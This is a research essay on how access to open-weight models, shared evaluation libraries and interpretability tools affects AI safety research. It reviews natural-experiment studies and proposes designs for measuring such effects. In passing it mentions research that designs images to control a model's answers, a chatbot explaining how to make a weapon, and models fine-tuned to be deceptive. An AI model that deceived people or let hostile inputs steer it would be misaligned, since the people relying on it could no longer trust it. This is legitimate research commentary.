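Language-model researchers were already becoming more active relative to the comparison group before LLaMA came out. Habibi calls this trend moderate and argues that it doesn't drive the results, because the estimate stayed high with a separate linear trend for each group. But that version also replaced the week-by-week effects with a straight line, so it no longer fully accounts for weeks when everyone was busy or on holiday.

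The period before the release is also short. The data run to at least Week 12, which leaves at most eight weeks before Week 0, starting around the end of December 2022. Those weeks include New Year and, for researchers in China, Lunar New Year. If academics took longer breaks than the programmers in the comparison group, the academics' baseline would be too low, and their return to normal work would look like both a trend that began before the release and an effect of LLaMA.

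In Week 0, activity among language-model researchers fell significantly. Habibi suggests that they were trying out the new model instead of working on their existing projects. This may be true of some, but without data on who used LLaMA, it's impossible to check whether the fall was concentrated among its users. Leaving out one week makes little difference to a three-month average. It would be more worrying if something else caused the fall, because the gap between the groups could then move for unrelated reasons in other weeks too.

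GPT-4, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, came out on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. To exclude its influence, Habibi used daily data from 30 days before LLaMA's release to 17 days after it, again without the first week. This leaves about ten days to detect an effect. The estimate is still positive, and a chart of the daily data shows no jump after GPT-4. But OpenAI also began selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT on 1 March, inside the shorter window.

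The comparison group is a bigger problem than any single rival release. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and interest in language models grew quickly throughout the study. The comparison group, people who maintain a game engine, was largely outside this surge, so the estimated effect of LLaMA includes anything else that made language-model research busier that spring. Habibi considered using other AI researchers instead but judged that language models affected them too. This objection is reasonable, but it leaves no group that shared the surge without being exposed to LLaMA.

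How Habibi selected the two groups may also explain part of the result. Habibi identified language-model researchers from papers collected in January 2024 and mentions no cut-off at the release date. Someone who started a project in March 2023 and published it that autumn would count as exposed, but someone whose project failed might never enter the data. This selects for people whose activity rose in 2023. The comparison group includes anyone who had ever contributed to a long-running project, and some of them had probably moved on. Defining the exposed group only from papers published before the release would remove much of this problem.

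Habibi acknowledges most of these limits, including that the busy period and the lack of data on LLaMA's use make causal claims difficult, and aims to show that opening a model can stimulate research, not to measure by how much. But the abstract makes the stronger claim that the release "led to an increase in research-related activities". The study is good evidence that language-model researchers became more active on GitHub in the spring of 2023, but weak evidence that LLaMA was the reason. It also doesn't separate safety research from other work.

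### An assistant for some programming languages

A better comparison is possible when a tool reaches only some users at first. When GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, launched in October 2021, it supported the programming languages Python and Rust but not R or Haskell. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, explain that the underlying model could handle all four. The company left out R and Haskell for commercial reasons, such as the prospects for selling corporate licences.

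The study matched 1,187 Python packages, which are collections of reusable code, with the same number of R packages, and 1,373 Rust packages with as many Haskell ones, so that each pair had similar activity before the launch. Afterwards, commits to Python packages rose by 37 percent relative to R, and commits to Rust packages by 54 percent relative to Haskell. The synthetic version of the method gives increases of 27 and 34 percent. Neither language pair shows a significant difference in trends before the launch.

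This design is stronger than the LLaMA study's because the comparison group also consists of people who write and maintain shared code, so a general rise in open-source work would affect both sides of each pair. But it has only two pairs of languages, and anything else that favoured Python over R in 2022, such as the growth of AI software written in Python, would be counted as an effect of Copilot. Yeverechyahu and colleagues calculate their standard errors as if each package were a separate case, although Copilot's support varied only by language. The cell-line study had a similar weakness, with 108 articles but only three collections.

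The matching may also exaggerate the effect for Python. The Python packages came from a list of the 2,000 most popular, while the R packages came from R's whole central archive. To match a popular Python package, an R package had to be highly active, and some probably were only because they had an unusually busy two years. Their activity would tend to fall back afterwards, with or without Copilot.

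More commits don't necessarily mean more new ideas. In Python, commits that added a new function, which usually means a new feature, rose by 26.5 percent, while other commits rose by 39 percent. In Rust, nearly all of the increase was in projects that were already busy. If AI research responds the same way, a new tool could produce many small improvements to popular code and little work in neglected areas.

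The study could also compare programmers with and without an AI assistant for only about a year. Yeverechyahu and colleagues ended it at the end of 2022 because ChatGPT then gave R and Haskell programmers a capable assistant. A year is long enough to measure changes in commits but too short for most research projects.

### ChatGPT and researchers in poorer countries

ChatGPT reached nearly everyone at once, so studies of its effects have to compare groups that were more and less exposed to it. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) tests whether ChatGPT helped researchers in poorer countries publish in international journals, for example by improving their English. It treats fields where writing matters a great deal, such as marketing and education, as highly exposed, and fields such as geometry and condensed matter physics as less exposed.

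The main analysis covers 154 countries and ten fields. It compares the change in exposed fields with the change in other fields, and then compares that difference between poorer and richer countries. It found no clear effect on the number of articles, with an estimate of −0.021 on a logarithmic scale and a standard error of 0.038. About 39 percent of the combinations of country, field and year had no articles, so the study must have adjusted the counts before taking logarithms. Chen and Roth warn that an estimate produced this way isn't really a percentage.

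Among poorer countries, those that had published more before ChatGPT seemed to gain more in the exposed fields afterwards, with an estimate of 0.064 and a standard error of 0.027. This does not show that AI helps countries that have research capacity but lack polished English, because these countries had already been growing faster in the exposed fields for years. After the study allowed for that trend, the estimate fell to −0.014, with a rough 95 percent interval of −0.07 to +0.05. The original estimate lies outside this interval, so adjusting for the trend did more than make the estimate less precise.

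The one finding that survived is that the share of first authors from poorer countries rose in exposed fields relative to unexposed ones. Compared with 2022, the relative increase was 3.7 percentage points in 2023 and 2.9 points in 2024, and earlier years show no comparable change. This analysis covers only two exposed and two unexposed fields, so a change in any one of them could produce the result. *Conversion Without Redistribution* calls its estimates descriptive, not causal.

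The study also shows how quickly a measure of exposure can go out of date. Geometry was a sensible choice for a less exposed field while researchers mainly used AI to polish their writing. But by 2026, mathematics was among the fields where Contaldi found the largest jump in papers, so a study that used the same classification for that year would partly reverse the more and less exposed groups.

### AlphaFold and the proteins nobody had solved

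Exposure can be measured better in biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. In July 2021, researchers gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes. The system's accuracy had surprised most experts, so few researchers could have changed their plans long before the release.

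Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, reasoned that AlphaFold's predictions were mostly redundant for proteins whose structure was already known from experiments, but new for the rest. Of the roughly 570,000 well-documented proteins in the study, only 8 percent had an experimental structure before the release. After the release, basic research on the unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the solved ones. Papers on the unsolved proteins also became much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less plausible that an unrelated shift in interest caused the increase.

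They found no similar increase in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimates are noisy and cover only three years, and companies often keep such tests private. Biologists may have to learn more about what these proteins do before anyone can use them as drug targets.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, measured each protein's exposure to AlphaFold2 by the quality of the prediction, using the share of the protein that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. They then counted new experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. For proteins predicted entirely with high confidence, new structures rose by 41 percent. Further structures of proteins already in the archive, which may show the protein in another shape or attached to a drug, rose by 64 percent. First structures of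 unsolved proteins did not rise.

This exposure is not random, because AlphaFold2 makes better predictions for proteins with well-studied relatives, and research on those proteins might have grown faster anyway. Mohnen and Gans therefore allow proteins with different histories to follow different paths after the release, but this adjusts only for characteristics they could measure.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether experimental work increased. Hill and Stein found that the total number of new experimental structures hardly changed, while Mohnen and Gans write that AlphaFold2 increased experimental activity. But their 41 percent estimate compares well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so it could arise if laboratories moved from the second group to the first. The year effects would absorb any change common to all proteins, so this design can't show whether total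 activity grew. Hill and Stein's flat total doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how many experiments there would have been without AlphaFold2.

The evidence also conflicts on the direction of the effect. Hill and Stein describe a 2026 study by Qian, who found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. This is hard to reconcile with a 41 percent rise for such proteins, though it fits better with the lack of growth in first structures. A laboratory has less reason to work out a shape that AlphaFold has already predicted, but the prediction makes it easier to study how the protein moves or what binds to it. Whether the effect is positive or negative could therefore depend on which experiments a study counts.

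Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, report that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of publications in top journals. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) finds that AlphaFold's estimated effect on how much structural biologists worked with computer scientists declined from 2022 to 2024. It attributes the decline to simpler tools, which made the computer scientists less necessary. If so, a study that ended in 2022 would have made a temporary need for help look like a lasting change in how biologists work.

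AlphaFold is the most convincing of these cases because records from before the release show how much was known about each protein. They make it possible to identify which proteins' study could benefit from the release without relying on what researchers did later. There is no comparable record of unsolved problems for language models, and one model can affect almost any project that uses text or code.

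### What researchers do with model weights

Knowing which research would be impossible without weights is useful even without a causal estimate. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 for *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025). The papers all mentioned one of eight families of open models, including LLaMA's successors. They found 258 that needed access to weights, or 242 after removing duplicates, and identified seven uses.

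| Use | What researchers do | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task | 67% |
| Examination | Study its weights and internal processes | 27% |
| Compression | Make it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Change it in some other way, such as editing a layer | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Extend its general knowledge with a large body of text | 8% |
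| Combination | Merge models, or connect one to an image system | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how it runs on different computers | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many papers did more than one of these things. Several of the examples are safety research. One group in Singapore found layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that help the models refuse harmful requests, then edited those layers to make the models harder to trick. Another group designed images that controlled a model's answers more than 80 percent of the time.

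For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that used them. In nearly all of these, researchers only entered prompts and studied the answers. Eight papers used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune a closed model, and the reviewers had to search specifically for those. Such services limit which training data and methods researchers can use, and reveal very little about what changes inside the model.

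The two groups differ partly because researchers choose which models to use. A researcher who only wants to send prompts may well prefer a closed model, which is often more capable and easier to use, while one who wants to examine a model's internals has to pick an open one. The reviewers removed papers that only sent prompts to open models, so the shares in the table describe only papers that needed weights and don't show how much of all AI research depends on them.

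The effect of having some open model is also different from the effect of one more release. Of the papers that needed weights, 58 involved Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and 66 involved Mistral, which came out that October. If Meta had kept Llama 2 closed, many of the 58 teams could probably have done similar work with Mistral a few months later. But most of them could not have done it if every developer had kept its models closed, unless they trained their own. The review is strong evidence that researchers need some open models, but it provides little evidence on the value of any particular one.

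Miller and colleagues also note that developers could in theory let outside researchers study much more of a closed model without publishing its weights. If they did, the alternative to an open release might be controlled access for approved groups, which would still permit some of this research. Companies have so far limited such access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Conclusions that closed models can't support

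Researchers can publish papers on closed models, but their conclusions may be less reliable. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe three problems:

- **Versioning.** A company can change or withdraw a model at any time, so nobody can be sure of repeating an experiment. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between March and June 2023.
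- **Credit assignment.** A chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software. If it refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.
- **Information restriction.** Users usually see only the text of an answer. They don't see the probabilities the model gave to other answers, or what happened inside it.

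How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the versions stay fixed and the surrounding software is known | Yes |
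| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

The last entry is "sometimes" because researchers can't tell from the weights alone how a model came to behave as it does. To find out whether certain training data made a model deceptive, for example, a researcher may need the data and copies of the model saved during training. A few models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with both, but most open-weight models do not.

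Much safety research needs only the first row. One conversation in which a closed chatbot explains how to make a weapon is enough to show that its safeguards can fail. But researchers need a stable comparison and some knowledge of the surrounding software to claim that the next version is safer, or that a particular training method made it safer.

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. This is sound advice for questions about language models in general, but it has a drawback for safety research because the most capable models are often closed, and a result from a smaller open model may not apply to them. An experiment on a closed model may be harder to repeat but more relevant to the systems people use. Michaelov and colleagues agree that studies of how deployed systems affect people should test the actual product.

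The argument also implies that a study of open releases should measure more than the number of papers. Suppose 50 teams a year test safety methods on closed models, and a new open-weight model leads 30 of them to switch to it. The number of papers stays at 50, so counting papers would show no effect. But other researchers could now repeat 30 of the experiments exactly and look inside the model when a method fails.

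## Designs that could measure the effect of alignment testbeds and open models

Earlier natural experiments suggest six ways to measure how access to testbeds and open models affects safety research.

| Design | Unit | Access shock | Control group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | An evaluation | A maintained library adds it | Similar evaluations still waiting | Papers that run it |
| Restriction lifted | A research group | A developer publishes the weights of a model it had only sold access to | Groups studying a model that stays closed | Experiments that need weights |
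| Licence change | A research group | A developer starts to allow commercial use | University groups, which already had permission | Papers with company authors |
| Loss | A group with a project under way | A developer withdraws the model | Groups whose models remain | Projects finished, dropped or moved |
| Uneven tooling | An open model | Somebody publishes tools for studying its internals | Similar models without such tools | Studies of the model's internals |
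| Researcher-level access | An applicant | A lottery or cut-off score decides who gets in | Applicants who lost or narrowly missed | Everything the applicant produces |

### Conditions that AI lacks

A properly frozen cell line stays useful for decades, so Furman and Stern could track citations as they diverged over ten years. AI models go out of date within months. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks product lifespans. Closed models then become unavailable. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) compared the publication dates of biomedical papers with the retirement dates of the models they used and found a median gap of 538 days. An effect that builds up as slowly as it did for cell lines may never have time to appear.

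Releases also coincide. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 later that month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Developers also choose which models to open, whereas a budget cut at the Salk Institute had nothing to do with any particular cell line.

Finally, researchers switch easily between models and often use several at once. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Papers that used any open-weight model used a median of three. The same paper can therefore count for both the treated model and its control.

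Suppose 100 papers a year each test three of six similar models, so each model appears in 50 papers on average. A developer releases a seventh model, and every team adds it to its tests. The new model appears in 100 papers and the others still average 50, but the total is still 100 papers. Because a model can appear in more papers than others without its release having led to more research, most of the designs in the table follow research groups instead of models.

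### Evaluations moved into a common library

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will carry out a harmful task. Authors usually publish one as a paper with some code, which other people may struggle to run. In November 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a library called Inspect Evals with two partners, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It contains new versions of published evaluations that run on AISI's free testing software, Inspect AI. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organizations had been building the same benchmarks separately. By May 2026 the library held more than 120 evaluations, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

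The access shock happens when an evaluation joins the library, and the public code history records the date. As with cell lines, several things change at once, because the evaluation becomes easier to find, easier to run and less likely to contain mistakes. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how contributors rewrite the code, test it and run leading models on part of the data. If a score differs from the published one by more than 5 percent, contributors look for the cause.

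The design assumes that, without the library, use of the chosen evaluations would have grown at the same rate as use of the others. This is doubtful because the maintainers look for evaluations that have citations, come from well-known groups and are still difficult for the best models, and researchers were probably turning to those anyway. The study is most likely to fail for this reason. The maintainers also try to fill gaps in neglected areas, which would instead bias the estimate downward, but nobody knows by how much.

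Evaluations that the maintainers wanted but had not yet added would make better controls. The maintainers publicly request particular evaluations, and some requests wait longer than others for a volunteer. Volunteers may prefer fashionable topics, so delays caused by staffing would give a more convincing comparison. In a funding request from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer contributors promptly but expected to have fewer than 45. An evaluation that was ready that autumn but had to wait for a reviewer is comparable to a Celera gene that became public in 2003 instead of 2002.

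A later rule change could help separate certification from access, which the cell-line study could not do. Since 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals has listed new evaluations without hosting their code. It checks mainly that the code is public, fixed to one version, able to run and accurately described. Researchers can still find these evaluations in the same catalogue, but nobody has to reproduce their published scores. The lower bar may attract weaker evaluations, so the fairest comparison is between those that joined just before the change and those already in development when it came. There may be only a handful of these, and users have to install each listed evaluation separately, so access also changed slightly.

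A count of papers would miss some of the library's effect because many of its users don't publish. These users include AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The library probably helps them mainly by saving time. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the safety organization Apollo Research expected that converting its existing evaluations to the new software could take weeks. A survey of the hours saved per evaluation would therefore measure how well the library serves its purpose more directly than a count of papers.

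Researchers could start building the sample from UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue that links evaluations to their original papers. The catalogue also covers a second collection, Inspect Harbor, whose evaluations should not serve as controls.

### How large an effect a study could detect

Suppose 20 safety testbeds join a library and 20 similar ones don't. Twenty is realistic because most of the nine categories in Inspect Evals cover general abilities such as coding and mathematics rather than safety. Suppose also that each testbed attracts 5 follow-on papers a year, and a researcher counts them for the two years before the first group joins and the two years after. That gives 20 × 5 × 2 = 200 papers in each of four cells (treated and control, before and after).

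The estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of ratios used earlier for citations:

$$b = \ln\frac{\text{treated after}/\text{treated before}}{\text{control after}/\text{control before}}$$

If papers arrive independently, the variance of the logarithm of a count is roughly one divided by the count. The four variances add up, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{200}}=\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{200}}\approx 0.14$$

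A result is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84). That is about 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, and $e^{0.40}$ is about 1.49, so the smallest rise that this study could reliably detect is about 49 percent.

Real counts vary more than this because one popular paper can lead to many others, and a testbed can fall out of use once models solve it. Only stable differences in popularity cancel out, so these changes add to the variance. If they make the variance five times larger, the smallest detectable rise is about 143 percent.

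| Testbeds in each group | Papers in each cell | Smallest detectable rise | With five times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 49% | 143% |
| 50 | 500 | 28% | 75% |
| 120 | 1,200 | 18% | 44% |

With 20 testbeds in each group, a study could easily miss effects as large as those estimated in biology. If deposit raised use by 30 percent, as the licence change did for mice, the study would have a 46 percent chance of finding a significant result with the smaller variance and a 13 percent chance with the larger. A gain of 71 percent, one of the estimates for cell lines, would be easy to detect with the smaller variance, but the study would have only about a 40 percent chance of detecting it with the larger.

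Obsolescence makes this worse. If the testbeds stay current for only six months after deposit, each later cell has 50 papers instead of 200, and the smallest detectable rise increases from 49 to 87 percent even without the extra variance.

A small study can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. With a standard error of 0.14, an estimated rise must be at least 32 percent to be significant. If the true effect is 20 percent, every significant positive estimate will be too large. A funder who reads only the successful studies would conclude that libraries work much better than they do.

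### Closed models whose weights come out later

Like Celera's genes, a few AI models have become free to use after a period of restriction. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports that xAI used the model in 2024 before publishing its weights. Until then, outside researchers could only send it prompts, through xAI's chatbot or paid interface. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the model under the name on its download page and dates the release to August 2025, under xAI's own licence. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* describes that licence as restrictive about commercial derivatives.

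A study could measure the effect of releasing Grok 2.5's weights by following groups that had already published on the model and checking whether they did more experiments that need weights, on any model, after the release. Counting papers that study Grok 2.5's weights would not measure this effect. No outsider could study the weights before the release, so the count would rise from zero even if the same teams would otherwise have studied Llama.

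Groups that had studied Grok 3 could be the controls. Musk promised that its weights would follow in about six months, but Wolfrath and colleagues list it as a commercial model that xAI retired in May 2026. The design assumes that, without the release, both sets of groups would have started working on model weights at the same rate.

Michaelov and colleagues' framework suggests a further check. Open weights should increase research on a model's internal workings but make little difference to studies that only need to show that a behaviour can occur. If both kinds of study increase equally, publicity is a more likely cause than access.

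The most likely failure is that hardly anyone uses Grok 2.5's weights. The files take up about 500 GB, and running the model requires eight GPUs with at least 40 GB of memory each. Most researchers work with much smaller models. Dong and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters accounted for 44 percent of mentions of open-weight models of known size. A group that wanted to start working with weights in August 2025 could more easily have picked the smaller of OpenAI's two new models. If the study found no effect, that might only mean that Grok 2.5 was too big to be widely used.

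xAI had also released an earlier model, Grok-1, in March 2024. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, notes that it came under Apache 2, a permissive licence, and also needed very powerful hardware. Adding it gives a second event but doesn't solve the problem of size.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 for non-commercial research. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that let most companies use it commercially; those with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Llama 2 was also a better model, trained on more data and available in a version tuned for conversation, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the licence from the effect of the improvements. DuPont's similar change of terms for engineered mice avoids this problem because the mice themselves did not change.

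Universities could already use LLaMA for research, so the new licence should have mattered mostly to companies. A researcher could compare the change in company groups' output with the change in university groups'. There would be enough papers to count, because Miller and colleagues found company authors on about half of the papers that needed open weights. But about 35 percent of the papers had both academic and company authors, and the researcher would have to decide in advance how to classify them.

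This comparison isolates the licence only if the better model helped both kinds of group equally. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because many companies were starting language-model projects in 2023 regardless of Meta's licence. The effect on safety research may also have been small. Industrial research laboratories could already get access under Meta's original terms, and copies of LLaMA were circulating on file-sharing sites within about a week, so researchers willing to ignore the terms could also get it.

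Changing the licence terms of an existing model would make a much cleaner experiment. Microsoft released its small model Phi-2 for research only in December 2023, then switched it to the permissive MIT licence in January 2024. The weights stayed the same, but the few weeks of use before the switch are too few to show a trend. A developer who waited a year before changing the licence would create a better test, if people still wanted the model by then.

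### Models withdrawn from use

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI shut down many of its older models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1. It had announced the date on 22 April (OpenAI, *Deprecations*), and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that the shutdown went ahead. Much research had relied on these models. Dong and colleagues counted 6,513 papers in the ACL Anthology alone that used GPT-4.

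The unit here would be a research group with a project under way, and the outcome would be whether the group finished the project, dropped it or moved it to another model. The design assumes that if no models had been withdrawn, projects on the withdrawn models would have progressed like projects on the models that remained.

Good controls are scarce because the models that remain available are soon retired too. Groups using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 seem a natural choice, but they can serve as controls for less than three months after the shutdown, and they have probably spent some of that time preparing to switch models. On 14 October, nine days before the shutdown, OpenAI announced that it would remove the main versions of both models on 14 January 2027.

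Researchers who used different versions of GPT-4o could be compared, because the October shutdown removed the May 2024 version and left those from August and November 2024. The two groups were presumably much alike. But users of the May version could switch to a later one by changing a few characters in their code, so there may be no loss to measure. It is also hard to tell who used which version, since only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models that Dong and colleagues found gave an exact version.

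Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study of laboratory accidents suggests a more promising comparison. Scientists who lost specialized material suffered far more than those who lost only generic equipment. A closed model is generic equipment to a group that only sends it prompts, but a version that a group has fine-tuned, for example to make it deceptive, is more like specialized material such as an engineered mouse. OpenAI shut down customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same October day, and customers can't download the weights of such models. If the pattern from the accident study holds, groups with fine-tuned versions should have lost more work than groups that had only sent prompts. The groups that fine-tuned may also be more skilled or better funded, so a study would need to compare changes in each group's output.

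Publication dates are a poor guide to when losing access to a model affected research. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and Wolfrath and colleagues found that a third of the 172 papers that used it came out afterwards. Six months' notice also lets groups hurry to finish their experiments, so output would rise before the shutdown and fall after it even if no research was lost. Researchers should therefore date each experiment by when the group ran it.

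A sudden withdrawal would avoid the rush. On a Monday in March 2023, the week after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI announced that it would end access to Codex, a programming model, by Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* estimated that about a hundred papers had used it. But after complaints, OpenAI's chief executive said that researchers could keep access, The Decoder reported. Anthropic similarly let researchers apply to keep using Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies. In both cases, researchers faced something closer to extra paperwork than to a complete loss of access.

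Open-weight models allow a better comparison. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that lost access to ten of its fifteen models in June and July 2026, when the company hosting them stopped serving them. One was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Groups that ran their own copies could keep using it, so a researcher could compare them with groups that had been using the hosted version at the same time. The model's age and popularity would be the same for both, although groups with their own hardware are probably richer.

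The most likely result of any of these events is that most groups switch models within days and the study finds little loss. That would still be useful to know, especially if they switch to open models. In *Deprecation notice*, one developer replying to OpenAI's announcement planned to move to Mistral or other stable open models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

### Interpretability tools for some models

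Some open models come with better research tools than others. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, some of which people can recognize, such as one that responds to legal language. Training hundreds of them takes more computing power than most university groups have. Gemma Scope covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

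Meta's Llama 3.1, released that month, included a model of similar size but no such collection, so it could serve as a control. A researcher could adjust for each model's popularity by dividing the number of studies of its internals by the number of papers that only fine-tune it. Suppose Gemma 2 has 30 studies of its internals and 60 fine-tuning papers, while Llama 3.1 has 40 and 160. The ratios would be 0.5 and 0.25, so Gemma 2 would have twice as many studies of its internals as Llama 3.1 after adjusting for popularity.

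That comparison assumes that the ratios would have been equal without the tools, and there are almost no earlier data to check this. Google released the two larger Gemma 2 models only five weeks before Gemma Scope, and the smallest on the same day. The control group lasted only until October 2024, when other researchers published a similar collection of tools for Llama 3.1. Even if the estimate were correct, the entire effect could come from interpretability researchers switching from older models to Gemma.

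Having too few models would also weaken the test. If a developer randomly chose two of four models to receive tools, there would be only six possible choices, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. Choosing five of ten models allows 252 possible choices, which is enough for a convincing test. An organization that plans to build tools for ten open models could publish them for five chosen at random and release the rest six months later. This would delay the tools for half of the models, but some delay is unavoidable if the tools take months to build.

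### Lotteries and cut-off scores

The remaining design follows people who apply to a programme for computing time or special access to a model. Such programmes often have more good applicants than places. If a programme fills its places by lottery, the applicants who get one differ only by chance from those who don't. The study would compare everything the two groups produce, including work that uses other resources.

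A lottery can exclude weak applications. Suppose 300 groups apply for 100 places. The programme could accept the best 50, reject the weakest 150 and draw lots for the other 50 places among the remaining 100. If each group writes 2 papers a year, the 50 winners would produce about 200 papers in total over two years, and so would the 50 losers. The testbed example also has 200 papers per cell, but this design has only two cells, so the standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.10 and the smallest detectable increase falls from 49 to 32 percent. With five times the variance, the smallest detectable increase would be 87 percent instead of 143.

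Some losers will find access elsewhere, and some winners won't use theirs. Suppose 80 percent of winners and 30 percent of losers end up with access, and winners publish an average of 0.2 more papers a year than losers. The lottery can be used as an instrument, like the journals' data-posting rules, and the effect of access is 0.2/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4 papers a year for groups that had access only because they won. If winners share access with losers at the same university, the estimate will be too low. Running the lottery among universities instead of groups would reduce this problem but require more universities.

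If a programme refuses to allocate access by lottery, a cut-off score is the next best option. Applicants who score 71 when the cut-off is 70 should be much like those who score 69. Only applicants near the cut-off provide a good comparison, so the sample is smaller. Reviewers also must not know where the cut-off will fall. Anthropic's staff already review applications from outside researchers who want to use Claude Opus 3, and they could run such a study if they also scored each application and kept the records.

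OpenAI has restricted fine-tuning with rules that resemble a cut-off. On 7 May 2026, it barred organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on its self-service platform from starting. From 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The July rule is a poor natural experiment. OpenAI seems to have announced it in the May notice, in which case any organization with a fine-tuned model could keep its access by sending that model a single request before July. The organizations that lost access would then mostly be those that didn't want it.

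The May rule took effect on the day of the notice, so organizations had little chance to react. An organization that first tried fine-tuning on 5 May and was allowed to should therefore be similar to one that first tried on 9 May and was refused. OpenAI would have to share its records of successful and refused attempts. The study might show whether the refused groups turned to open-weight models. The most likely problem is too few researchers on either side of the date, since Miller and colleagues found few papers that fine-tuned closed models even before the restriction.

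### Which designs to try first

I would rank them as follows, from most to least promising for a funder who wants to know whether access causes safety research.

1. **Researcher-level access by lottery.** Chance takes care of selection, and following people takes care of most displacement. Somebody has to organize the lottery, though.
2. **Deposit in a library.** The existing records would support a study now, but a convincing one needs random order or delays unrelated to an evaluation's promise.
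3. **Loss of a model.** Shutdowns are frequent, have exact dates and affect many groups. They show the cost of an interruption, which may be quite different from the benefit of opening a model.
4. **Uneven tooling.** It could move up to second place if a toolmaker chose the order of release at random.
5. **Licence change.** Most safety researchers could use LLaMA under its first licence, so Llama 2 is a weak test even if the analysis is perfect.
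6. **Restriction lifted.** The question matters most to the debate on open models, but so far the candidate models have been old, very large or both.

None of these designs would measure the value of having any open models at all, which could be much larger than the value of access to one more resource.

### What to record and randomize before launch

A funder gets most of these advantages by planning before anybody has access. The first step is to keep a dated list of every eligible item and its reviewers' scores, including the items the programme rejected. Without those, nobody can reconstruct a control group later.

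The next design is to randomize wherever capacity forces a choice. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week cohorts in which one manager supervises five to ten volunteer engineers. Such a programme could sort 20 suitable evaluations into ten pairs with similar subjects and citations, randomly choose one from each pair to convert first, and convert the other a year later. Four cohorts would give 40 evaluations in each group. Inspect Evals no longer accepts code for new evaluations, but its maintainer, which *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) names as the nonprofit Generality Labs, could randomly choose some of the evaluations it only lists for a full quality check and publish the results. All the listed evaluations would be equally accessible, so any difference in use would come from certification.

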